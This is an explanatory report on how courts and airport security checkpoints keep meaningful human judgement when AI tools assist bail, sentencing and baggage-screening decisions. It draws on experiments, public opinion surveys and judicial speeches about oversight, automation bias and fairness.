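# Keeping human judgement in court rulings and security screening when AI assists

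## What it means for a person to keep the decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Courts and security checkpoints apply a stricter version. Their systems may score a defendant, match a face, summarise a file or raise an alarm, but a judge or an officer makes the decision about the defendant or the traveller.

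In Dane County, Wisconsin, an arrested person first appears before a judge at what is commonly called a bail hearing. The judge can order a signature bond, which requires no deposit for release, or cash bail, which does. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in which the judge received a risk score for a random share of these hearings. A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to miss court or face a new arrest. This one, the Public Safety Assessment, grades each risk on six levels and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A fixed formula converts the scores into a recommendation, which the judge is free to reject. The judge departed from the recommendation in 24.5 per cent of cases when it was provided, and the judge's choices differed from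 the formula's in 30.1 per cent of cases when it was not, so the score made some difference, though not a large one.

The second case is airport baggage screening. An X-ray image of a cabin bag appears with a red frame round something that may be a knife, and the screener has a few seconds to click "OK" or "Not OK". Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment of this kind with 30 certified screeners and 31 students, reported in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. Half of the participants worked with a detection aid that was 75 per cent reliable. The aid raised an alert for every bag that held a gun or a knife, but it also raised alerts on harmless bags and sometimes framed the wrong object in a bag with a weapon. A screener who checks only the framed object in such a bag, perhaps a hairdryer, may let the weapon through.

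### The jobs that AI does

The terms "AI in the courtroom" and "AI at the checkpoint" cover at least seven jobs, and each job leaves something different for the person to do.

| Job | What the system produces | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | An order or route for cases, such as urgent files first | Looking into the pile marked as routine |
| Predicting | A probability, such as the chance that a defendant misses court | Choosing how much risk to accept and what to do about it |
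| Matching | A likely link between two records, such as a traveller's face and a photograph on a list | Confirming that both show the same person |
| Detecting | A mark on something that may be present, such as a frame round a possible knife | Judging the marked object and searching the rest of the image |
| Summarising | A short version of a long file | Finding what the short version omits |
| Drafting | Text for an order or a ruling | Reaching a view of the case that does not come from the draft |
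| Recommending | A named outcome, such as cash bail or a bag search | Accepting that outcome or departing from it |

Summaries and drafts now tend to come from large language models, which are AI systems trained on text. Most risk scores use much simpler methods. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that the weights in the Public Safety Assessment appear to come from an ordinary statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

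The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and the bail case shows why that is useful. A 35 per cent chance of re-arrest is a prediction, but someone has to set a threshold before it can be called "high risk". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this choice depends on values and cannot be settled by data. Whoever wrote the formula has therefore made part of the judgement before any defendant arrives. The prediction is also not enough to decide on bail, because some defendants would be re-arrested with or without it. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Triage Score* that a risk score estimates what a person would do if released without bail, not whether bail would change it.

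A recommendation is the closest of the seven to a decision, since only a click or a signature separates them. Drafting is close behind, because a draft that a judge signs unaltered is the ruling. How close sorting and detecting come to a decision depends on what happens to the cases the system does not pick out. The trade magazine Airport Improvement reported, in an article on the trial of a weapons-detection algorithm at the Las Vegas airport, that US officers had to review every carry-on scan themselves and the algorithm gave them a second look. According to the same article, the finished product should reduce manual reviews significantly. If officers eventually saw only the images the detector had flagged, which is called alarm-only viewing, the absence of an alarm would be the decision for every other bag.

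Predicting and summarising can settle a case if the person deciding has no other information, even though these tasks seem the furthest from making the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of the person's role mostly use two terms. *Human in the loop* means that no decision takes effect until a person has approved it. *Human on the loop* means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. If the person does nothing, the gate stays shut, but the switch leaves the process running.

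Small design details can change whether a person is in the loop or on it. The baggage experiment counted a screener who had not answered after 20 seconds as having seen no target. That rule is harmless in a laboratory, but at a real checkpoint it would clear bags by default, and a screener who seemed to be in the loop would actually be on it. The person's role can also differ from one step to the next. Under alarm-only viewing, the screener is in the loop for flagged bags but may have no role in handling the rest.

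Neither phrase establishes who really made the decision, so this report also distinguishes machine-assisted from machine-made decisions. A *machine-assisted decision* is one that a person makes after seeing an AI output about the case. A *machine-made decision* is one whose outcome an AI system determines, whether or not a person signs it. Baum and Laux say that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. They think a person on the loop with a real capacity to intervene may offer better protection. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on liability and oversight, similarly reads the EU's AI Act as requiring a human who can override the system, not merely one who is present.

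An *override* is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. For example, a Dane County judge overrides the AI by ordering a signature bond when it recommended cash bail. The share of decisions that are overrides is only partial evidence of who decides. A substantial share is decent evidence that the person is not just approving the AI's recommendations, but a share near zero is harder to interpret, because the person may not be thinking or the system may usually be right.

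### What a reviewer needs

*Meaningful review* is review by a person with the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different result. Baum and Laux similarly ask for capacities, information and authority. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by researchers from several disciplines, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also include the time and resources an organisation allows. They warn of an "illusion of human control" where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

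To keep the decision, a person needs enough information to form a view that does not simply repeat the output. A judge needs the file and the inputs behind the score, and a screener needs the whole image. The person also needs enough time to use that information, and skill in both the task and working with the system. European rules, for instance, require airport screeners to do at least six hours of image-recognition training and testing in every six-month period, and Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a study of 5,717 screeners in which detection improved steeply up to around 50 hours of training. Finally, the person needs the authority to depart from the output and have their decision stand.

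Real arrangements often meet these conditions only in part. In the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, a judge makes the first decision on release online, from a file, with no hearing. The file holds the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two (almost always from the arresting officer), the results of any criminal history search the judge chooses to run and, in some cases, the risk score with its nine inputs and a recommendation. Nobody speaks for the defendant or the prosecution. Even with so little information, judges who had the recommendation departed from it in just over half of the cases, mostly by imposing cash bail where the formula recommended release. In those cases the judge made the decision, whether or not it was a good one.

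Suppose a court keeps the online file but drops the safeguards. The screen opens on a name, a charge, a score of 5 and a box already ticked for cash bail. The magistrate has sixty files and one hour. Nobody has taught her what a 5 means, or how often people who score 5 miss court. She needs a supervisor's consent to change the tick, and the supervisor has gone home. She signs all sixty orders unchanged. The court can truthfully claim a human in the loop, because no order could have taken effect without her, but the formula determined all sixty outcomes.

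Restoring only one condition would not be enough in this court. If she had a whole day for the files, she still would not know what the score means, and if she were fully trained, she still could not change the box. Each condition does little without the others, so there is reason to check each one separately when assessing a review.

### Errors, and the pull of a machine's answer

A detector can miss a real threat or flag a harmless case, so measuring its accuracy takes two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of real threats it flags. If 100 bags contain knives and it flags 90, the hit rate is 90 per cent. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags, so 50 alarms on 1,000 harmless bags make a rate of 5 per cent. A US National Academies report on explosives detection describes the machine's false alarm as a wrong decision to send a bag to a human screener, who then tries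 to resolve the alarm on screen.

Making a detector more sensitive catches more threats but also raises more false alarms. Which error to prefer is a matter of policy, including when a person and a machine decide together. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Reject-priority" rule for sites with strict safety demands and a "Clear-priority" rule for sites with heavy traffic. Judges face a similar choice. A strict judge accepts more needless detention to release fewer people who go on to offend, and a lenient judge accepts the reverse.

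The *base rate* is the share of examined cases that contain what one is looking for, such as one bag in 100,000 holding a gun. A low base rate can make a poor tool look good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a population in which fewer than 5 per cent of arrestees reoffend. A model that never predicts reoffending would be right more than 95 per cent of the time, but it would be useless because it would never identify a reoffender. At checkpoints, a low base rate also means that most alarms can be false even when the detector is good.

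*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, as when a screener passes a bag with a visible blade because the display reads "No target". In a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites at second hand, automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI assistance. That figure is not a reliable estimate for judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of over-reliance in the available court studies, though these cover only a few risk tools, almost all in the United States.

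The evidence on screeners is more mixed. The certified screeners in the baggage experiment followed the aid more often than the students did, both when it raised an alert and when it reported no target, but only the students detected more with its help. Accepting "No target" was always safe in that experiment because the aid never missed a target, whereas a real detector can.

*Anchoring* is the influence that a number or draft seen first has on a later judgement. A judge who reads a risk score of "6 out of 6" before opening the file may set a higher bail than she would have set after reading the file alone. Unlike automation bias, anchoring does not require any trust in the source, so a judge who is openly sceptical of the score could still be influenced by it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list, among other experiments, a 2006 study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack on how irrelevant numbers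 influence the sentencing decisions of legal experts.

### Decisions with an answer to check

Anyone who doubts a screener's decision can open the bag and see whether it holds a weapon. But most cleared bags stay closed, so a checkpoint does not normally learn what its screeners missed. To test screeners on cases with known answers, many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded images of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this lets the airport measure screeners' performance and gives them feedback they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare.

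Bail decisions can be only partly checked. Courts can see whether a released defendant returns, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard such outcomes as comparatively clear benchmarks. Re-arrest is a weaker benchmark than failure to appear, since many crimes go unreported and arrests depend on how heavily an area is policed. A more serious problem is that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Unlike opening more bags in security screening, reviewing more case files does not help. Randomising which hearings receive the score, as in Dane County, solves part of this problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that researchers can then estimate the difference in error rates between a judge with the score and a judge without it, even though they cannot know either error rate.

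Often no measurable outcome shows whether a sentence or ruling was right. A sentence may aim at retribution or deterrence as well as at preventing further crime, so a defendant's later good conduct does not prove that the sentence was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the legal correctness of an opinion and the appropriateness of a damages award as examples of outcomes that are intrinsically difficult to measure. Two competent judges can disagree about either, and an appeal adds another legal judgement but no fact that could settle the question, as the contents of a bag can in security screening.

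An assessor can test a checkpoint's screener and detector together on planted weapons and count the misses. To find out whether a court's judges are still making the decisions, an assessor has to look mainly at how they review cases: what the judge read and in what order, how long it took, what reasons the judge gave, and whether the judge could have reached a different result.

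## What the public will and will not hand over to AI

Surveys in the United States show broad resistance to letting AI alone decide parole, hiring and other serious matters. Opinion is much more divided on decisions that AI only assists, and answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Experiments also show that people tend to consider a procedure fair if a human judge has the final say, even when that judge puts little effort into the case, which complicates the design of human review.

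### Assistance and the final call

Researchers at Rutgers University lead the National AI Opinion Monitor, which has surveyed US adults three times since October 2024. The latest wave surveyed 5,154 people online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would accept AI making the final decision unsupervised on parole, hiring, a loan, a college place or who gets a medical procedure first. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 per cent wanted no AI involved.

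On parole, 26 per cent of respondents took a position between these two and would let AI assist without making the final call. On hiring, 34 per cent did. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the survey report, concludes that people are somewhat comfortable with a role for AI as long as it does not have the last word. For parole that is a generous reading, since the people who reject any use clearly outnumber those who would accept assistance. More than a tenth of respondents gave none of these three answers on parole. They may have been unsure, or they may have accepted a final call by AI with a person supervising it (a human on the loop).

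A parole board cannot tell from these answers exactly what the public thinks of its risk score. Most such scores are simple formulas, but a respondent who hears "AI" in 2026 may well be thinking of a chatbot. Respondents' knowledge of AI was also limited. They judged whether 12 statements about it were accurate and on average got 48 per cent right, roughly what guessing would produce if everyone had to choose an answer. Daily users got 49 per cent right, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics. The answers on parole are therefore better evidence of who people think should decide than of how well any particular tool works.

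Using AI more has not made people noticeably calmer about it. The share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent in the latest wave, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 per cent. Among daily users, 48 per cent said they were worried, almost the same as among all adults. So far, these figures give little support to predictions that litigants will accept machine decisions once they are used to the technology.

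General confidence in AI also seems to follow party politics. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans. Yet majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation, so a court setting a policy for several years learns more from what people want done about AI than from how much they trust it this year.

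How well these percentages describe the whole country depends on how the researchers found their respondents. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, which lets pollsters calculate a margin of error. The Rutgers team used a non-probability sample. PureSpectrum, a market research technology company, ran the survey online with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the population on those traits and on education, internet use and whether people live in urban, suburban or rural areas. For example, if people without a degree made up 60 per cent of the population but only 50 per cent of a sample, each of their answers would count 1.2 times.

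Weighting can correct only for traits that the researchers measure. People who take online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. In that case the survey probably understates resistance to AI somewhat, though it could also overstate it. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but that figure does not apply to a quota sample, so small differences deserve little weight. The sampling method is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between fewer than 10 per cent and at least 45 per cent.

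### The poll in which many preferred an AI judge

An older survey, The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict* (2023), seems to point the other way. In it, 43 per cent of 2,002 Americans agreed with the statement "I would prefer an AI judge rather than a human one" for a potential court hearing. Majorities also agreed that AI could prevent long waits for hearings (62 per cent), counter human error and bias (60 per cent) and provide more equitable sentences (59 per cent).

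In a more recent poll, the National Center for State Courts, which supports the US state courts, surveyed 1,000 registered voters online in November 2025. *State of the State Courts* (2025) reports that a majority expected AI to do the courts more harm than good.

| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harris Poll, spring 2023 | 2,002 Americans | Whether they would prefer an AI judge to a human one | 43% agreed |
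| NCSC, November 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | Whether AI will harm or help the courts | A majority said it would do more harm |
| Rutgers, summer 2026 | 5,154 adults | What role AI should have in parole decisions | Under 10% accepted an unsupervised final call; 26% accepted assistance |

Much of the difference could come from the questions. The Harris Poll gave people a statement, and respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster offers. It also compared the AI with a human judge, so people who thought badly of judges had a reason to pick the AI. The Rutgers question was about what people would allow, and it mentioned the lack of human supervision, which draws attention to what could go wrong. The same person could agree with the Harris statement and still refuse to let AI make the final decision on parole.

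The Harris figures show that people want more from a court than equitable results. Fifty-nine per cent thought AI could provide more equitable sentences, but only 43 per cent preferred an AI judge, so at least 16 per cent of respondents thought AI could sentence more equitably and still did not prefer an AI judge.

Wording may also have affected what people said about the courts. Both pollsters asked about "equal justice to all". In the NCSC poll, 44 per cent agreed that state courts provide it, so at most 56 per cent denied it. In the Harris survey, 79 per cent agreed that courts do *not* provide it. The polls differed in other ways too, since NCSC asked registered voters about state courts two and a half years after Harris asked about courts in general. Libby Rodney of The Harris Poll suspected that anger at recent Supreme Court rulings had spread to the whole system. Still, a difference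 of at least 23 points on nearly the same phrase is a reason not to read much into a single percentage.

Distrust of human judges probably explains part of the support for AI judges. In the Harris survey, 58 per cent of respondents said they knew someone whom a court had treated unfairly, as did 68 per cent of Hispanic respondents and 79 per cent of Black respondents. Most of those who said the justice system had mistreated them would have been willing to risk an AI judge.

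However, distrust cannot be the whole explanation. The share of Americans who told NCSC that state courts provide equal justice fell from 62 per cent in 2014 to 44 per cent in 2025, yet the 2025 respondents were pessimistic about AI. People who think the courts favour the rich may expect them to keep doing so with AI. NCSC links the pessimism to news about fake evidence and about "hallucinations" (false statements invented by AI) in legal briefs and court opinions. The Harris Poll took place months after the release of ChatGPT, before most of that news. Attitudes also depend on what the AI is used for, since respondents to NCSC's 2024 survey supported AI tools that would improve access to the courts.

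### What people object to

Much of the resistance seems to come from concern about error. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments on how people see proceedings before human and AI judges, using scenarios about a consumer refund, a bail decision and a prison sentence. Participants rated the human judge as fairer, a difference now known as the human-AI fairness gap. The gap came more from beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge would be than from doubts about whether the parties could make themselves heard.

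A press account in Innovation Origins put the average fairness score at 4.4 out of 7 for human judges and slightly below 4 for AI judges. The gap was not very large, and human judges scored not far above the middle of the scale. An AI judge that offered a hearing and gave decisions people could interpret scored as well as a human judge who did neither, so part of what people find lacking in AI judges is good procedure, which human courts can also lack.

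People cite bias both for and against using AI. Most Harris respondents saw AI as a possible remedy for human bias, while Rodney cautioned that an AI system reflects the values and biases of its makers. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) cites a study by Harrison and colleagues in which people's dislike of algorithms in bail decisions depended partly on how false alarms fell across groups. To answer this objection, a court would have to publish error rates by group, because an overall accuracy figure does not show how false alarms are distributed.

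Other objections would remain even if the machine made no mistakes. Research on procedural justice, which studies why people accept a procedure as fair, separates how an authority reaches a decision from how it treats the person concerned. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that someone whose case a computer processes as a mere data point may not feel treated with dignity. This is close to the common complaint that a machine has no compassion. Another complaint is that nobody answers for the result. Disclosure matters here because people cannot challenge an AI evaluation they do not know about. In the Rutgers survey, 76 per cent wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and 77 per cent wanted schools to disclose when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6 per cent disagreed with either demand.

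*Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found that people also rated public decisions as fairer when they came with reasons, whether a human or a machine had decided. Reasons with enough detail about the individual case improved the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones, which largely closed the gap between the two. An institution could use this finding to explain its decisions better, or to make a poor decision look more acceptable, since a well-written explanation doesn't prove that anyone considered the case.

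### Policing and checkpoints

People's views of AI depend on the decision being made, so attitudes to AI judges are a poor guide to attitudes to baggage screening or face recognition. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared three areas in which governments might use predictions: school admissions, matching refugees with towns, and predictive policing, which forecasts crime to decide where to send officers. Participants read about a procedure, without learning the outcome of any case, and rated its fairness. In one version a human decided alone, and in another the machine did. In the other two, a human either used the machine's assessment as additional information or relied on it more often than not.

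Participants gave full automation the lowest scores and a human who used the prediction as additional information the highest. The pattern was similar in all three areas, but participants rated the policing procedures less fair overall and were more critical of human decisions in policing. Beliefs about accuracy partly explained the differences between procedures. People apparently saw combining human judgement with the prediction as a way to use more information without giving up human control.

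Several studies in the same review found conditions under which people prefer machines to human decision-makers. In a study by Nagtegaal, public employees rated full automation as fairer than human decisions for simple tasks, but less fair for complex tasks that are hard to quantify. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black officers. Participants in a study by Araujo and colleagues rated algorithmic decisions as fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe, which is hard to reconcile with the resistance to AI in parole.

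Travellers might accept more automation in baggage screening than in a police face match, but this is only an inference from studies of other decisions, and the results on severity show how easily such an inference can fail. The screener's question is narrow, someone can open the bag to check, and a false alarm usually delays the traveller by a few minutes, whereas a wrong face match can lead to an arrest. A checkpoint operator that wants to rely on public support would need to ask the public about its own procedure, including who makes the final decision and what happens to a person after a false alarm.

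### Adding a human reviewer

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a human reviewer can remove the fairness gap in courts. In two experiments with 7,651 participants in total, people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but kept final authority. The researchers call the last arrangement, which corresponds to a human in the loop, a hybrid procedure.

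The experiments also varied how thoroughly the human judge reviewed a case. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Hermstrüwer, 2026), which summarises a draft of the study, describes both thorough and brief reviews in the purely human court and in the hybrid one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of these court descriptions, so any systematic difference in ratings should come from the description rather than from differences between participants.

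Participants again rated the purely algorithmic court as less fair than the human court. But when a human reviewed the AI's recommendation, even briefly, participants on average rated the court as no less fair than one with a human judge and no AI. This does not show that people like having AI in court.

Chen and colleagues report that the hybrid procedure removed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Earlier versions of the study described the racial difference differently. Langenbach (2025), in *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, summarised a draft with one experiment and more than 4,800 observations, in which the gap persisted among Black participants but was significantly smaller than among White participants. By March 2026 the draft included a second experiment, and Hermstrüwer reported that Black participants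 rated the hybrid courts as substantially less fair than White participants did.

These statements are compatible, because Langenbach compared one group's ratings of different courts, while Hermstrüwer compared different groups' ratings of the same court. But the changing description suggests that the result for Black participants is less settled than the main finding, which was the same in every version. One possible explanation is that a human reviewer reassures only people who trust human judges. The Harris figures on unfair treatment fit this, but the experiments would need to measure trust in judges to confirm it.

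The experiment's results appear to conflict with the Rutgers survey, in which about half of the respondents rejected any use of AI, even to assist. Part of the explanation is that participants in the experiment each rated one court and never chose between courts, so those who read about the hybrid court had no court without AI to compare it with. Two courts can also receive the same mean score even if some people strongly object to one of them. The survey is the better guide to what people would choose if asked, but the experiment probably comes closer to how they react when they hear about a procedure that already exists.

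Participants in such experiments also read about somebody else's case and have nothing at stake. A defendant who learns that the judge looked at her file for a minute before setting cash bail may be much less forgiving.

### Approval without scrutiny

If people do not distinguish a thorough review from a brief one, a court can make a flawed algorithm seem legitimate by putting a judge's name on its output. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing".

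Public approval therefore cannot show whether a review is real. Evidence helps decide between two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose an assessor thinks a court's judges are equally likely to be reviewing recommendations properly or merely signing them. She then learns that 70 per cent of local residents consider the procedure fair. If about 70 per cent would say so in either case, she should still think the two possibilities equally likely.

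The problem is probably worse in practice than in the experiment. Participants read how much work the judge had done and were still satisfied with a brief review. Residents of a real county rarely know how much work the judge does. They hear that a judge makes every decision, which would be true even of the imagined magistrate who signs sixty bail orders in an hour without understanding the scores. A survey in her county could find strong support for a procedure in which the formula determines every outcome.

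The 2023 study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggests that people care at least a little about how much a human is involved. Participants gave the highest ratings to a human who treated the prediction as additional information and lower ratings to one who mostly relied on it. They still rated the human who mostly relied on it about as highly as a human deciding alone. People may reward extra human involvement in school admissions or policing but not in court, or the two studies' descriptions of limited involvement may have given different impressions. The difference hardly matters for an assessor, because in both studies a limited human review was enough to match the rating of a purely human decision.

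One possible remedy is to tell people more about the review, such as how many minutes a judge spends on each file and how often she departs from the recommendation. This might make approval depend more on the quality of review, but the experiments give limited reason to expect this, since a plain statement that the review was brief did not bring the fairness gap back. Publishing these figures is still useful because lawyers, journalists and auditors can examine them, even if most residents do not.

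Public opinion still matters. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people who see a procedure as fair are more likely to accept the authority behind it and obey the law. A court therefore has good reason to find out whether the public accepts its procedure, and the Rutgers results are a good reason not to let AI make the final decision on parole.

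Approval also gives an institution little incentive to pay for careful review. A judge who spends twenty minutes on each file costs far more than one who spends a minute. If both earn the same fairness rating, a court that watches only its ratings will see no reason to fund the extra nineteen minutes.

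## Deciding which decisions a person must make

People tend to approve of a human judge even when the judge does little, so a court cannot use public approval to work out which decisions need one. Lawyers and judges also argue for keeping a person in charge by citing the independence of courts, the duty to give reasons, the need for mercy, the right to a hearing and the danger of relying on tools that nobody in the court understands. The strength of each argument depends on the decision.

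### An independent tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, thinks an AI system can probably never be such a tribunal. In *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, a speech he gave in Sydney in August, Vos (2026) acknowledges that some people disagree.

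In *Without Fear or Favour*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2026), the President of the King's Bench Division in England, treats judicial independence as something that institutions have to protect. She traces English judges' security of tenure to the Act of Settlement of 1701, after which only an address of both Houses of Parliament could remove them. No comparable rule protects an AI model, so a ministry that disliked a run of rulings could ask the supplier to update the model without having to remove a judge.

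A legislature could close that gap, for instance by giving an independent body control of the model and freezing the version in use. The argument from independence is therefore strong against a tool that a ministry buys and a company updates, but it does not rule out every possible machine.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech from April, Vos (2026) makes another argument, which holds however well the machine is built. A government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a final court ruling is that person's last chance to challenge the result. If a machine also made that ruling, the claimant could lose without any person having considered her case. This is a reason to have a person at the end of the process, but not at every stage. Vos leaves open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

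### Reasons and the person who answers for them

Judges give reasons partly so that the losing party and an appeal court can test the result. A language model can write text that serves this purpose, since anyone can check its facts and law. Sharp objects that an explanation generated afterwards is not necessarily the reason for the original output. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said much the same in a public lecture that UChicago News reported.

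Human judges may not give their real reasons either, so some of their rulings would also fail a test of sincerity. Posner's "paradox of the official story" is the gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they actually reach them.

A better version of the argument is about who answers for the reasons behind a ruling. Sharp says that judges are accountable through open hearings, reasoned judgments, appeals, ethical rules and discipline. An appeal court can correct a model's ruling, but nobody can discipline the model, and the company that built it did not consider the case. Stein et al. (2026) make the related point that interpreting the law legitimately takes more than putting words on a page, which any human or computer can do.

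Answerability matters most when the law allows either result. Posner said that in such a case he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". A parking dispute over whether a payment arrived before midnight leaves less to argue about, because the payment record shows when it arrived.

### Discretion and mercy

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that judging cannot be reduced to logic. He thinks AI cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", and that a judge's moral and emotional response is part of judging (*Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Scottish Legal News).

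Sentencing law in England and Wales leaves room for mercy. Courts must follow the official sentencing guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice, and someone has to recognise when it would be. Some offences have no guideline, such as taking poison to end one's own pregnancy. Sharp describes a 2023 appeal by a woman who had pleaded guilty to that offence. The court reduced and suspended her sentence for legal reasons that it set out in public. It disapproved of a letter in which leading doctors and academics had asked the sentencing judge for leniency. Mercy of this kind is part of applying the law, which makes it easier to defend than a judge's private sympathy.

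In *Judge AI*, Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) tested how sympathy for a defendant affects a language model's rulings. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case was based on a real one from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (Posner and Saran, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). It had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Comparing the rulings shows which of the two differences mattered to the decision-maker.

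Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, and sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while students in the earlier experiment ruled like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

Posner and his collaborators found a similar contrast in a choice-of-law problem, where the court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. UChicago News reports that the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

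Supporters of AI judges can read these results as a clear success, because a war crimes appeal should not depend on whether the defendant seems likeable, and people in the same legal position are entitled to the same answer. But the AI behaved like the students, and Posner and Saran note that most people would not want students on the bench, so the similarity is a doubtful recommendation. Experienced judges may depart from a rule because they see that it would work badly in a particular case. A Washington Post column, which the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reproduces in part, said the result shows the fallibility of human judges, their superior wisdom, or perhaps both.

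Which reading is right depends on what the law requires of the judge. If a defendant's character has no bearing on a legal question, ignoring it is correct. But in sentencing, remorse or hardship can be legally relevant, and a model that ignored them would make a legal error. The war crimes experiment does not show whether GPT-4o would give hardship its proper weight where the law requires it. The experiment also spread only 31 judges over four versions of a case, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A court that wants to use AI in sentencing would need to test it both on cases where the law calls for leniency and on cases where it does not.

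### Being heard

The rule that a decision-maker must hear both sides is justified because it is unfair to decide against people without listening to them, and because a judge who has heard both sides is more likely to be right. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, add that a hearing is worthwhile only if the judge might be persuaded. But a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate is also a poor judge.

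Suttle and Lillis designed an experiment to measure where language models stand between these extremes. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and chose cases in which the judges had disagreed, as a sign that the legal question was hard. Some models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of varying quality for each side. Other models acted as judges and received the facts with a selection of those arguments. If a model's ruling changes when only the advocate changes, the advocacy caused the difference. Suttle and Lillis also varied the order of the arguments, in case the models favoured whichever side came first or last.

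They found that how persuadable a model appears depends on whether it hears two opposing advocates or only one. A court therefore learns little about a model's suitability from seeing whether a single user can persuade it. Earlier research they cite found that larger models and models built to reason step by step were harder to persuade, but that models were easier to persuade on subjective questions than on factual ones. Hard legal questions are often partly subjective.

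No single score on this test is the right one. The parties get no real hearing if advocacy never changes the model's conclusion, but a model that is easily swayed would favour whoever can afford the better lawyer, or the better AI system to write the pleadings. Human judges may also be easily swayed, so a fair test would give them the same pairs of arguments.

A model that weighed arguments perfectly would still meet only part of the demand for a hearing. Someone facing prison may want another person to understand what happened before condemning her. That wish deserves less weight in a dispute about a late parcel, where the buyer probably cares more about the refund. Sumption also predicts that people will be less willing to accept decisions against them from a machine. The fairness experiments cannot confirm this, because their participants had nothing at stake.

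### Tools that courts cannot inspect

Sharp warns of what she calls system capture. Courts could come to rely on a few commercial systems that outsiders control and update without anyone noticing. She expects courts to move gradually from standard prompts and summaries to standard risk scores, and eventually to standard outcomes. Judges would remain formally independent, but "hidden dependencies" would shape their answers before they had finished reasoning.

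This danger can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Sharp notes that a model the executive buys may legitimately reflect the executive's priorities, and that one designed for speed and settlement may give too little weight to a public hearing. The Justice Gap reported that in June 2026 the UK's Justice Secretary, David Lammy, announced plans that included AI tools to help judges identify cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings. The way such a tool defines "ready" could affect how long a defendant waits, even though the tool would not decide any cases.

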